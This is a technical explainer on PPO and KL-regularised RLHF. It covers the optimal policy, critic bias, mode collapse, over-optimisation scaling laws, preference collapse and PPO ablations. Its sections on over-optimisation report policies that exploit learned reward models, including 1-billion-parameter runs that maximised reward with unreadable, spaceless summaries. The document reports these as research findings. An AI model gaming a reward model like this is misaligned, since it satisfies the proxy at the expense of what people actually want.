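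Some implementations also adjust RLHF's β during training. Ziegler and colleagues raised β by up to 2% per adjustment when the policy's divergence from the reference model was above a chosen level, and lowered it in the same way when the divergence was below that level. These adjustments change π* itself until the policy's divergence reaches the chosen level. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a fixed β, as most implementations did by 2024.

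### The critic and the soft value

The critic learns the current policy's average return, not the soft value V, which determines the token probabilities of π*. At the start of the example, it should predict 0.5 for the bare prompt and 1.25 after "Yes", whereas the soft values are 0.768 and 1.36.

The difference at the prompt, 0.268, is exactly β KL(π‖π*), because the average penalised reward is J. As the policy improves, the two quantities approach each other, and under π* they are equal at every prefix. The critic's target therefore changes with the policy. An accurate critic lets PPO improve the current policy a little, whereas accurate soft values would give π* immediately.

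### Does the missing Z make PPO unstable?

Rafailov and colleagues used the theory to explain why PPO can be unstable. They rewrote the objective as minimising KL(π‖π*), which changes the reward from r(x, y) to r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The extra term does not change the optimum, but they argued that without it the policy gradient could have high variance, making learning unstable. A learned value function could replace the term, but might be hard to train.

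We can check the variance part of this argument in the three-response example. The table gives the variance of the one-sample gradient estimate at the start of training, summed over the three logits. In the right-hand column, every reward is five points higher, which leaves π* unchanged.

| Baseline subtracted | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 19.2 |
| The policy's average reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
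| β log Z | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The best possible constant | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Leaving out a baseline can greatly increase the variance. In this example, the offset multiplies it by 30. β log Z is a constant for each prompt, like any other baseline, and subtracting the policy's average reward removes the offset just as completely. Here, β log Z does somewhat better than the average reward and slightly worse than the best constant, 0.94.

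Rafailov and colleagues also interpret an earlier practice, subtracting the score of a human-written answer, as a one-sample estimate of the missing term, β log Z. The estimate is poor. If the human answer were drawn from the reference model, its score would average 0.5 in the example, while β log Z is 0.768. The score is still a valid baseline because it does not depend on the policy's sample, although its randomness adds noise.

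PPO already has a baseline, the critic, so the argument does not show that leaving Z out hurts PPO. The narrower claim that critics are hard to train well may still be true, but that is an empirical question that a later section takes up.

### The layers of approximation

With exact gradients, a network that could represent any distribution, and no early stopping, the policy could keep improving until it maximized the objective. A real run departs from these conditions in several ways.

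The first limitation is that PPO learns from a finite number of samples. C, the best response, has a 10% probability under the reference model, so four samples miss it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). When they do, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to A and B. If C's probability rose only in rounds that sampled it, the seven rounds above would become about fourteen on average. Larger batches help, and so does the network's generalization from one prompt to others.

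PPO can find responses that would take an impractical number of samples from the reference model, because it samples from the policy as training updates it. Each improvement can make the next one more likely to be sampled. This requires intermediate responses that earn gradually higher rewards. If the policy never solves a pass-or-fail task, every sample scores zero and the reward gives no direction for improvement.

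The value network, or critic, adds a different kind of error. The reward model's score usually arrives at the last token, and GAE passes it back with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ per token. At λ = 0.95, the score has a weight of only 0.6% at a token 100 places before the end. Nearly all of that token's training signal about the quality of the response comes from the critic's intermediate predictions. If the critic remains wrong, more samples do not remove the resulting bias. Zhong and colleagues suspect that PPO gets weaker results in open-source implementations partly because it is designed for a reward at each step but receives a score for the whole response.

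Because PPO reuses samples, every gradient step after the first relies on responses from a slightly outdated policy. The ratio ρ_t corrects for the change in a token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of only 1.02, the response has become 52 times as probable.

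Clipping limits this error but introduces another. It discards the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved beyond the clipping range in the desired direction. Lambert points out that this can hold back rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a piece of reasoning. For example, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 leaves the range at 0.012.

The ratio's denominator can also be wrong, because in some systems the software that generates responses runs on slightly different weights from the software that trains the policy. Liu proves that, for an idealised update with a KL penalty, sampling from a distribution other than the one in the denominator typically biases the solution towards responses that are common in the data. A learned function of the prompt that absorbs the normalising constant would remove this bias.

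The network may be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites proofs that, for some language models and quite simple pass-or-fail checks, no model that generates text token by token can reproduce the original model's distribution over passing responses.

Training also stops, because the budget runs out or because people begin to prefer earlier versions. After any number of idealised rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(c r/β), where c rises from 0 to 1. This is the exact optimum for a KL coefficient of β/c. With α = 5β, stopping after three rounds gives the optimal policy for a coefficient of about 2β. Such a run would fall short of its target but still earn the most reward possible for its divergence from π_ref. Real PPO doesn't guarantee this, since its errors can also push the policy away from these optima.

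More computation reduces the errors from finite samples and early stopping, but errors from the critic, clipping and the network's limited capacity can remain no matter how long training runs.

### Why PPO can drop good responses

PPO reduces KL(π‖π*), which penalizes dropped responses as lightly as the KL penalty does. If the policy drops responses that hold a share m of π*'s probability and keeps the others in the right proportions, the divergence is log(1/(1 − m)). For a share of 90%, that is 2.3 nats. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses β = 0.05, at which this divergence lowers the objective by only 0.12 points.

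Such losses are hard to notice from samples. Suppose the policy in the example gives A a probability of 0.424, B 0.576 and C zero, which keeps A and B in the same ratio as in π*. Both A and B then have a penalised reward of 0.347, so every sample has an advantage of zero and training stops 0.42 points below the optimum. A policy can therefore have equal penalised rewards across its samples without having reached π*.

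A language model would still give C a small probability, say 0.001. C's advantage would then be about 6.3, but the policy would produce it only once in a thousand samples. Recovery would be possible but slow, because the average push on C's logit would be 0.006, compared with 0.15 at the start of training.

Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*) because the policy can supply the samples. Minimising KL(π*‖π) instead would penalise omissions severely, but that divergence is an average over responses from π*, and sampling from π* is intractable, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes. It can still be minimised in some cases. Korbak and colleagues mention a method, generative distributional control, that does this and gets comparable results.

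PPO's output can lack variety because its target, π*, lacks variety too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the familiar contrast between the two directions of KL carries over poorly to RLHF-style training, because the penalty also helps to define the target. They find that the target tends to be concentrated when β is small or when all correct answers earn equal rewards. The formula for π* shows the same. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a policy that always answers C is nearly optimal. And if two correct answers earn the same reward but the reference model gives one of them 100 times the probability of the other, π* does too. Before blaming PPO for repetitive output, it therefore makes sense to check how varied π* is at the chosen β.

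Limited capacity can lead a network to a narrow policy even when the optimal policy, π*, is varied. Dymetman gives an example with five responses. Three are correct, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. At a very small β, π* is almost the reference model restricted to correct answers, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. The first is correct 93% of the time and would have to shift 7% of its probability to match those proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer, so it would have to shift 54%. The first diverges from the reference model by 0.78 nats less, while the second gets 0.05 points more reward. Below a β of about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective, so even perfect optimisation would choose the less varied policy.

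### What theory guarantees

Over the space of all distributions, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so the objective has a single local maximum, which is also the global maximum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this property to show that the best policy gives every action nonzero probability if the reference model does.

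A policy network can move through that space only by changing its weights, which determine the probabilities in a complicated way that can create local peaks and flat regions. Dymetman notes that standard gradient methods are therefore not guaranteed to reach the best policy the network can represent. In a miniature language model with 27 possible responses, he found that training from the reference model collapsed at small β. The gradients were exact and the model could represent the target, so neither sampling noise nor limited capacity can explain the collapse.

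In standard theory, gradient ascent converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the gradient estimates are correct on average and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. PPO's estimates are not correct on average when λ is below 1 and the critic is imperfect. The 2015 paper on GAE warns that this bias can prevent convergence or lead to a solution that is not a local optimum, even with unlimited samples.

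The theory behind trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor, starts from the average of ρ_t Â_t and subtracts a sufficiently large penalty on the greatest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. The result is a lower bound on the new policy's performance, so a round that raises the bound cannot make the policy worse. PPO's clipped objective is also a lower bound, but only on the average of ρ_t Â_t, which may be a poor guide to performance once the policy has moved. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) observes that dropping the KL term removes the guarantee of improvement. Even with that guarantee, the policy could stop improving well short of π*.

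## Small-scale measurements: how close PPO comes to the optimal policy

Measuring a policy's distance from π* requires log Z, which is impractical to estimate for most prompts. Estimating it is practical when responses are short and π* is close to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues chose such tasks and measured how far PPO's final policy was from π*.

### Bounding log Z

Rearranging the identity for the objective gives

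KL(π‖π*) = log Z(x) − J(π)/β

We can estimate J(π) from the policy's own responses, so the only missing quantity is log Z. Zhao and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on it.

For the lower bound, the program draws n responses from a sampler q and estimates Z by importance sampling, as the average of their weights π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/q(y | x). This estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. For the upper bound, the program replaces one of the n responses with an exact sample from π*. Such a sample tends to have a large weight, which makes the logarithm too high on average. Both bounds approach log Z as n grows.

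In the three-response example at β = 1, log Z is 0.768. With one response from the reference model, the bounds on log Z are 0.50 and 1.06, and with two they are 0.60 and 0.94. Zhao and colleagues used 500 responses from a network that approximated the target, so their bounds were nearly equal, and they used the midpoint as their estimate. Any remaining error in log Z shifts the figures for all training methods equally, so the differences between them do not change.

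The opposite divergence, KL(π*‖π), is an average over responses from π*, so estimating it requires many exact samples from π*. The team could get them because its rewards were log probabilities and β was 1, which makes exp(r/β) a probability. They drew responses from the reference model and kept each one with that probability. Collecting 2,000 exact samples for one task took several hours.

### PPO's distance from its target

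In the first task, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a" with 20 tokens. The reward was the log of a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium, a model about ten times as large, continued "I bought this" with ten tokens, and the reward favoured one-star reviews.

In the third task, infilling, the story model had to write 15 tokens that led up to ten given ones, and the reward was the log-probability of the given ending. Exact samples are very easy to get here, because one can let the model write all 25 tokens and then hide the first 15. The results are averages over 2,000 endings. In a shorter version, the model wrote two tokens before a single given one.

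The table compares PPO with the best of five other methods in each column.

| Task | KL(policy‖target), PPO | Best other method | KL(target‖policy), PPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Infilling, 15 tokens | 19.37 | 13.27 | 14.07 | 4.90 |
| Infilling, 2 tokens | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.14 |

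On the stories, PPO had the lowest KL(policy‖target), the divergence it minimises, of the methods compared. The remaining 0.98 nats is still substantial. At β = 1, it leaves the objective 0.98 points below its maximum, a loss as large as dividing the classifier's probability for every response by 2.7. Two other methods had a lower KL(target‖policy), which penalises a policy for dropping good responses.

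On the reviews, PPO had the highest average KL divergence of the six methods in both directions. The 95% confidence interval for its KL(policy‖target) was ±0.31 over five random seeds, compared with ±0.01 on the stories, so individual runs must have ended at quite different distances from the target. Every method trained the same kind of small network on top of a frozen GPT-2 Medium, and the best one reached 0.55, so limited capacity does not explain PPO's larger divergence.

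Infilling gave the worst results. PPO's KL(policy‖target) was 19.37 nats, which means that a response sampled from its policy is typically about 260 million (e^19.37) times as probable under that policy as under the target. The best method, distributional policy gradient, trains on samples from the target to minimise KL(target‖policy). It was given exact samples from the start, whereas PPO had to find good beginnings by trial and error. An ordinary RLHF run has no such samples, so this comparison mostly shows how much they help. Two other methods that used exact samples ended slightly further from the target than PPO on KL(policy‖target), at 20.34 and 23.93 nats, but closer on KL(target‖policy).

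In the two-token version, PPO's KL(target‖policy) was nearly eight times that of distributional policy gradient. This is perhaps the most worrying result for PPO, because one would expect every method to get close to the target when the output is so short. It fits the theoretical concern that PPO can stop producing good responses and then rarely sample them again.

These figures may understate or overstate how close PPO comes to the optimal policy. The researchers searched over learning rates but did not tune the number of gradient steps per batch, which stayed at four. They gave every method the same number of samples, about 205,000 for the stories, roughly a tenth of what Ziegler and colleagues used per run. Longer training might have closed some of the gap. On the other hand, the tasks were easy for RLHF. The models were tiny, the first two tasks used a single prompt each, and β = 1 kept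 the target fairly close to the reference model. At a setting equivalent to β = 0.1, Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples and could not compute the upper bound. The results also omit the untrained model, so they do not show what share of the original distance PPO covered.

### The film-review frontier

One can also show that a policy is suboptimal without knowing log Z. At any given KL divergence from the reference model, the policy with the highest attainable reward is π* for some β. These policies form a frontier of reward against divergence. If a policy gets less reward than another at the same divergence, it is below the frontier and cannot be optimal for any β.

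Rafailov and colleagues ran this test on film reviews. The policy received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The reference model was GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to pick the more positive one in each of the six pairs. Their method, DPO, trained the policy directly on these pairs. PPO trained the policy against a reward model fitted to the same pairs and, in separate runs, against the classifier itself.

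The sweep contained 22 runs across all methods. The PPO runs used target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 training steps, the team measured each policy's average true reward and its divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the classifier as its reward.

The runs with the classifier are the informative ones because PPO trained on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain a low true reward. DPO reached a better policy with the same kind of network, so the network evidently had the capacity for one, and these PPO runs fell short of the optimum. How far short is unclear, since DPO's policies may also have been below the frontier.

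It is less clear that the shortfall is a limit of PPO itself. The researchers tried an off-the-shelf implementation and their own version, which normalised rewards, used batches of 1,024 and was tuned further, but the published sweep varied only the KL target, with four values. PPO has many other settings, which the next section covers, and a team introducing a rival method has less reason to keep searching for the best ones. DPO needed almost no tuning, which is a practical advantage, and it also did better in the team's summarisation test. But this experiment seems to show only that PPO, as they ran it, was clearly suboptimal on one easy task with one small model. A single well-tuned PPO run above DPO's curve would overturn the broader claim.

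### How PPO and best-of-N use KL

Best-of-N sampling provides another point of comparison. It draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, so it involves no training of the policy. Its divergence from the reference model is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking each response by u, the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. For a single response sampled from the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1, while for the best of N responses the density is N u^(N−1). The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is log N + (N − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/N for the best response, the log ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N.

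Best-of-4 therefore diverges by 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 by 5.9 and best-of-60,000 by 10.0. The derivation assumes that ties are negligible, so the true divergence is lower when a few responses hold most of the probability. In the three-response example, best-of-4 diverges by 0.52 nats and earns an average reward of 1.21. The optimal policy with the same divergence earns 1.26, so best-of-4 is almost on the frontier.

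PPO was much further from the optimal policy in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters on the kinds of prompts used for InstructGPT and found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same amount of optimisation.

Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty for diverging from the initial policy, but the comparison is still fair. The idealised rounds from the previous section, which penalise divergence from the previous policy with coefficient α, stay on the frontier without that penalty, because after k rounds the policy is the optimal one for β = α/k. The extra divergence must therefore come from PPO's approximations. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and these changes add divergence without increasing reward.

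They also note that PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This alone is not a sign of waste, because the idealised policy's divergence also grows with the square of k at first.

At a given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty reached a higher score from the reward model than those trained without it, so they were closer to the frontier. The experiments used mostly default PPO settings, and the authors warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to those settings.

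### True reward near the optimum

A policy closer to the frontier is better for people only if the reward model is right. Gao and colleagues could test this because they replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. PPO and best-of-N used only the smaller models' scores, and the gold model's score served as the true reward.

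Like the human ratings in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, true reward first rose and then fell, an effect called over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted the gain in true reward with

best-of-N: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. The team proposed this formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance.

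In this experiment, the KL penalty had no measurable effect on the relationship between divergence and true reward, as scored by the gold model. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve and stopped at different points along it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did move PPO closer to the frontier by raising the learned reward at each divergence, but the gold model's score did not measurably improve.

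PPO's inefficient use of KL also did less harm than one might expect. The curves for PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when the team compared them at equal learned reward instead of equal KL divergence, and PPO eventually reached a higher peak of true reward. KL divergence is a rough guide to where a reward model stops being reliable. Some of PPO's extra divergence may come from harmless changes in wording, which the objective penalises as heavily as changes that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

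Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in PPO fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) approximated π* directly, without training a policy. They drew 8,192 responses from a reference model for each of 128 prompts and weighted them by the exponential of a learned reward. The approximation holds only up to about 9 nats of divergence, since ln 8,192 is 9.0. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the learned reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

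The amount of preference data limited how much true reward even this near-optimal policy could gain. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain grew roughly in line with √log M. The fit had an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. Best-of-N gave almost the same results.

A simple model explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a policy may diverge from the reference model by at most K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain in true reward cannot exceed

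s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any others, so at best it can pick the winner from those 2pM, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n). Increasing the data 500-fold, as in the experiment, raises √log M by just 40%.

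The bound suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that limit, a better optimiser cannot improve the true reward further and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Real rewards were not quite normally distributed for the four prompts the team examined, and practitioners may collect comparisons differently from the way the bound assumes, so log(pM) indicates how the limit scales but does not determine what β should be.

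Given these results, choosing β is a separate decision from choosing how closely to approach π*. Getting closer to π* should help if β is large enough to keep π* in the region where the reward model is reliable. If β is too small, π* lies past the peak, and a PPO run that stops early may please people more than a perfect optimiser would.

### Preference collapse

Even with a perfect reward model, π* may be undesirable. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL-penalised objective distorts the preferences the policy learns. In extreme cases, which they call preference collapse, the policy gives almost no weight to what a minority prefers.

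The formula for π* makes this easy to check. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is log(7/3), so the optimal policy's odds of answering A are

(reference odds of A) × (7/3)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, π* gives A 70% of the time, matching the population. It gives A 84% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. The reference model can also distort the result. At β = 1, π* gives A 95% of the time if the reference model already gives it 90% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, π* gives it 21% of the time, even though the majority prefers A.

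The bias is in the target, so it does not depend on PPO's errors. Xiao and colleagues add that early stopping cannot fully remove it, because training still moves toward that target. Their argument complements the one by GX-Chen and colleagues that a small β produces a target with little variety.

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the preferences in the reward model exactly. Applying the bonus to all possible text would produce varied gibberish, as happened when Ziegler and colleagues used an entropy bonus without a reference model. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to responses that resemble natural language.

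They trained two models with PPO under each objective and measured the KL divergence between the policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. The new objective reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both objectives were trained with PPO, so the improvement came from the change in objective. Some of the remaining divergence probably comes from PPO's failure to reach the optimal policy, but the restriction to natural language may also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two.

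Whether a policy should match the population's preferences depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many of its customers would prefer a vegan dish to a spicy meat one. A model that always names the majority's favourite would mislead the chain. On a factual question, however, a 70–30 split among labellers usually means that some of them are wrong, and a policy that matched the split would give the less popular answer 30% of the time. In that case a developer wants the policy to concentrate on the preferred answer, which a small β makes it do by design.

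## Ablation experiments: the settings PPO depends on

A developer running PPO has to choose a dozen or so numbers that the theory leaves open. Some, such as β, define the optimal policy, but most only affect whether training gets near it. Researchers study these settings with ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method and keep the rest the same.

### What a developer has to choose

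The table shows two full PPO configurations. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used the more recent one to test whether edits to a model's weights survive further training. Huang and colleagues used the other to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation work.

| Setting | Glass and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 3–14 billion | 1–6.9 billion |
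| Task | Dialogue | Summarisation |
| Responses per batch | 256 | 512 |
| Total responses | about 107,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Longest response, tokens | 256 | 53 |
| Learning rate, policy | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Learning rate, critic | 0.00001 | 0.000003 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ | 1 | 0.95 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The two values of β differ by a factor of 50, but the reward models have different scales, so the difference is only weak evidence of which policy could move further. The choice of λ suits the response length. At λ = 0.95, the final score's weight at the first token is 7% for a 53-token response, but would be about 0.0002% for a 256-token one.

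A developer must also decide how many gradient steps to take on each batch. A program can split the batch into minibatches and take a step on each, or go through the whole batch several times. Both methods get more updates from responses that are slow to generate, but the later updates then use responses from an outdated policy. Huang and colleagues went through each batch four times, with one gradient step per pass.

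### A fixed β or a KL target

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix the divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments to make runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) comparable. Their controller computes the relative error in the divergence, limited to 20% either way:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. With a target of 6 nats, a policy at 6.6 nats has an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. The rise reaches its maximum of 2% at 7.2 nats.

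The controller adjusts β towards the Lagrange multiplier for the chosen divergence limit. It reaches the right value only if the policy's reward is close to the highest achievable at its level of divergence. If PPO makes changes that increase divergence without increasing reward, that divergence also counts towards the target, and β settles higher than the constrained optimum requires.

The controller is also slow. Doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments, so a fast-moving policy can go far past the target before the penalty is large enough to restrain it. β then keeps rising for as long as the divergence is too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run where this happened. β started at 0.05, and partway through training the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. PPO without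 KL control reached a high reward, but with a much larger divergence.

A KL target therefore doesn't remove the need for a hyperparameter search. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control, tried starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, since higher divergence tended to go with repetitive text. Results selected this way may be much better than those of a typical first attempt.

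### Three changes that rescued PPO on code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported the largest effects. They started from a plain version of PPO with 64 responses per batch and added three changes one after another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter model on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

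For APPS, the table gives the percentage of problems that at least one of five programs solved, at three levels of difficulty. For CodeContests, it gives the percentage solved with 10 and with 1,000 attempts. A reward model that was not used in training scored the dialogue.

| Training | Dialogue | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests, 10 | CodeContests, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
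| Supervised only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

Plain PPO cut the model's pass rate on introductory problems by more than half. On CodeContests, it raised the pass rate with 10 attempts but lowered it with 1,000, as one would expect of a policy that has dropped some of its good responses.

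Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six of 64 programs pass and a poorly trained critic predicts a reward of 5 for all of them. The passing programs have an advantage of 5 and the other 58 have −5, so most of the batch trains the model away from what it usually writes. Normalisation changes these advantages to 3.1 and −0.3. Subtracting the average removes the critic's shared error and makes the advantages sum to zero across the batch.

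Normalising the advantages doesn't change π*, because they already include the KL penalty and so reward and penalty are rescaled together. But near π* the true advantages are almost zero, so the estimates are mostly noise, and dividing by their standard deviation scales that noise up to unit variance. As a result, the updates shrink only if the learning rate does.

A larger batch reduces noise in the gradient. Xu and colleagues' default was 512 responses, eight times as many as in the plain version, which cuts the noise by a factor of 2.8. Batch size matters more when successes are rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no success, compared with less than 1% for a batch of 512. With a 13-billion-parameter model, each increase in batch size raised the APPS pass rate at every level of difficulty.

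The last change updates the reference model during training, as a slowly moving average of the policy's weights. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference ties the policy too closely to the supervised model. But π* is defined relative to the reference model, so changing the reference also changes π*. If training reached the optimum k times, with the policy becoming the new reference each time, the result would be proportional to π_ref exp(k r/β), which is the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/k. The rise from 42.3% to 44.4% is therefore not evidence that PPO came closer to the original target, because the moving reference had replaced it with a less restrictive one.

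Lowering a fixed β did not have the same benefit. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the average APPS pass rate was 15.1% at β = 0.1, 14.1% at 0.05 and 13.0% with no penalty. The last result is surprising because, without a penalty, the objective is the reward alone, and passing the tests is almost exactly what people want from a program. The penalty may steady the training, keep the model from overfitting to the training problems, or preserve variety, which helps when a model has five attempts. The sweep can't separate these explanations.

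On dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012 to the score, although raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 still lowered it from 0.718 to 0.629. Dialogue is probably less sensitive to these settings than code because a reward model gives every response a graded score, while most programs score zero, and because the dialogue responses had at most 256 tokens, compared with 1,024 for code.

The table gives one result per row, with no spread across seeds. Each row also builds on the one above, so the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were made. The recovery from 18.0% to 38.1% is surely real, but gains of one or two points might disappear if the experiment were repeated.

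### Implementation details and failed runs

Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details that a working implementation needs, then trained models of three sizes with four seeds each. They used the same learning rate for every run, without searching for a better one. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. So PPO can work across a range of model sizes without retuning, at least on short summaries.

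Two of the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and produced summaries with no spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs had a higher penalised reward than the others, because the reward model's scores more than offset the divergence penalties of 2.5 and 4.3 points at β = 0.05.

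PPO succeeded in these runs, judged by the objective. Each seed had its own reward model, so the rewards don't show exactly which run came closest to its π*. But the reward models seem to be the weak point, since those of the smallest size agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. PPO may have produced readable summaries in the other two runs partly because it did not find the same exploit.

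A rising reward curve is poor evidence that training is going well. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes runs whose reward kept climbing while the quality of the text collapsed. It recommends monitoring divergence from the reference model, response length and perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token.

Some failures are bugs that make PPO's updates wrong, such as leaving dropout on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each pass, so the same token gets a slightly different probability each time. PPO's ratio is then not 1 even before the policy has changed. A difference of about 0.18 in the log-probability is enough to push the ratio out of the clipping range. The KL penalty becomes unreliable too, because it is also a difference of log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off at every stage.

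Rounding causes similar trouble. Many programs store numbers in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around −10 are 0.06 apart, so one rounding step in a token's log-probability changes its ratio by 6%. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In the models with fewer than 200 million, ratios exceeded a million in the first steps. Rounding a single log-probability cannot produce a ratio that large, so errors must have built up elsewhere in the calculation. Switching to 32-bit numbers and skipping any minibatch whose average ratio exceeded 5 together prevented the overflow.

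Another of their bugs kept the policy from changing but raised no error. They used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model, and some versions of the software marked these matrices as not trainable. The program still generated responses and computed losses as usual.

With the bugs fixed, all 15 combinations of model and dataset that Haque and colleagues tested trained without collapsing. But the reward improved by a statistically significant amount in only three, and worsened significantly in one. Each run used only 8,000 responses, so many of the policies may not have changed much. Glass and colleagues repeated one PPO run five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%. This consistency is only weakly reassuring, because PPO had barely changed the refusal rate, which was 12% before training.

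### Adding a constant to the reward

Adding a constant to the reward does not change π*, but *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) points out that it does change PPO's updates, so two reward models with identical information about preferences can lead PPO to different policies.

The reason is that the critic has to learn the constant. In the three-response example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the critic correctly predicts 0.5. The table shows where one round would end if every reward shifted by five points before the critic adjusted. It assumes that PPO fully maximises its clipped objective, averaged over all responses without sampling noise.

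| Shift in reward | Advantages of A, B, C | Probabilities after the round |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.48, 0.39, 0.13 |
| +5 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0.52, 0.36, 0.12 |
| −5 | −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.28 |

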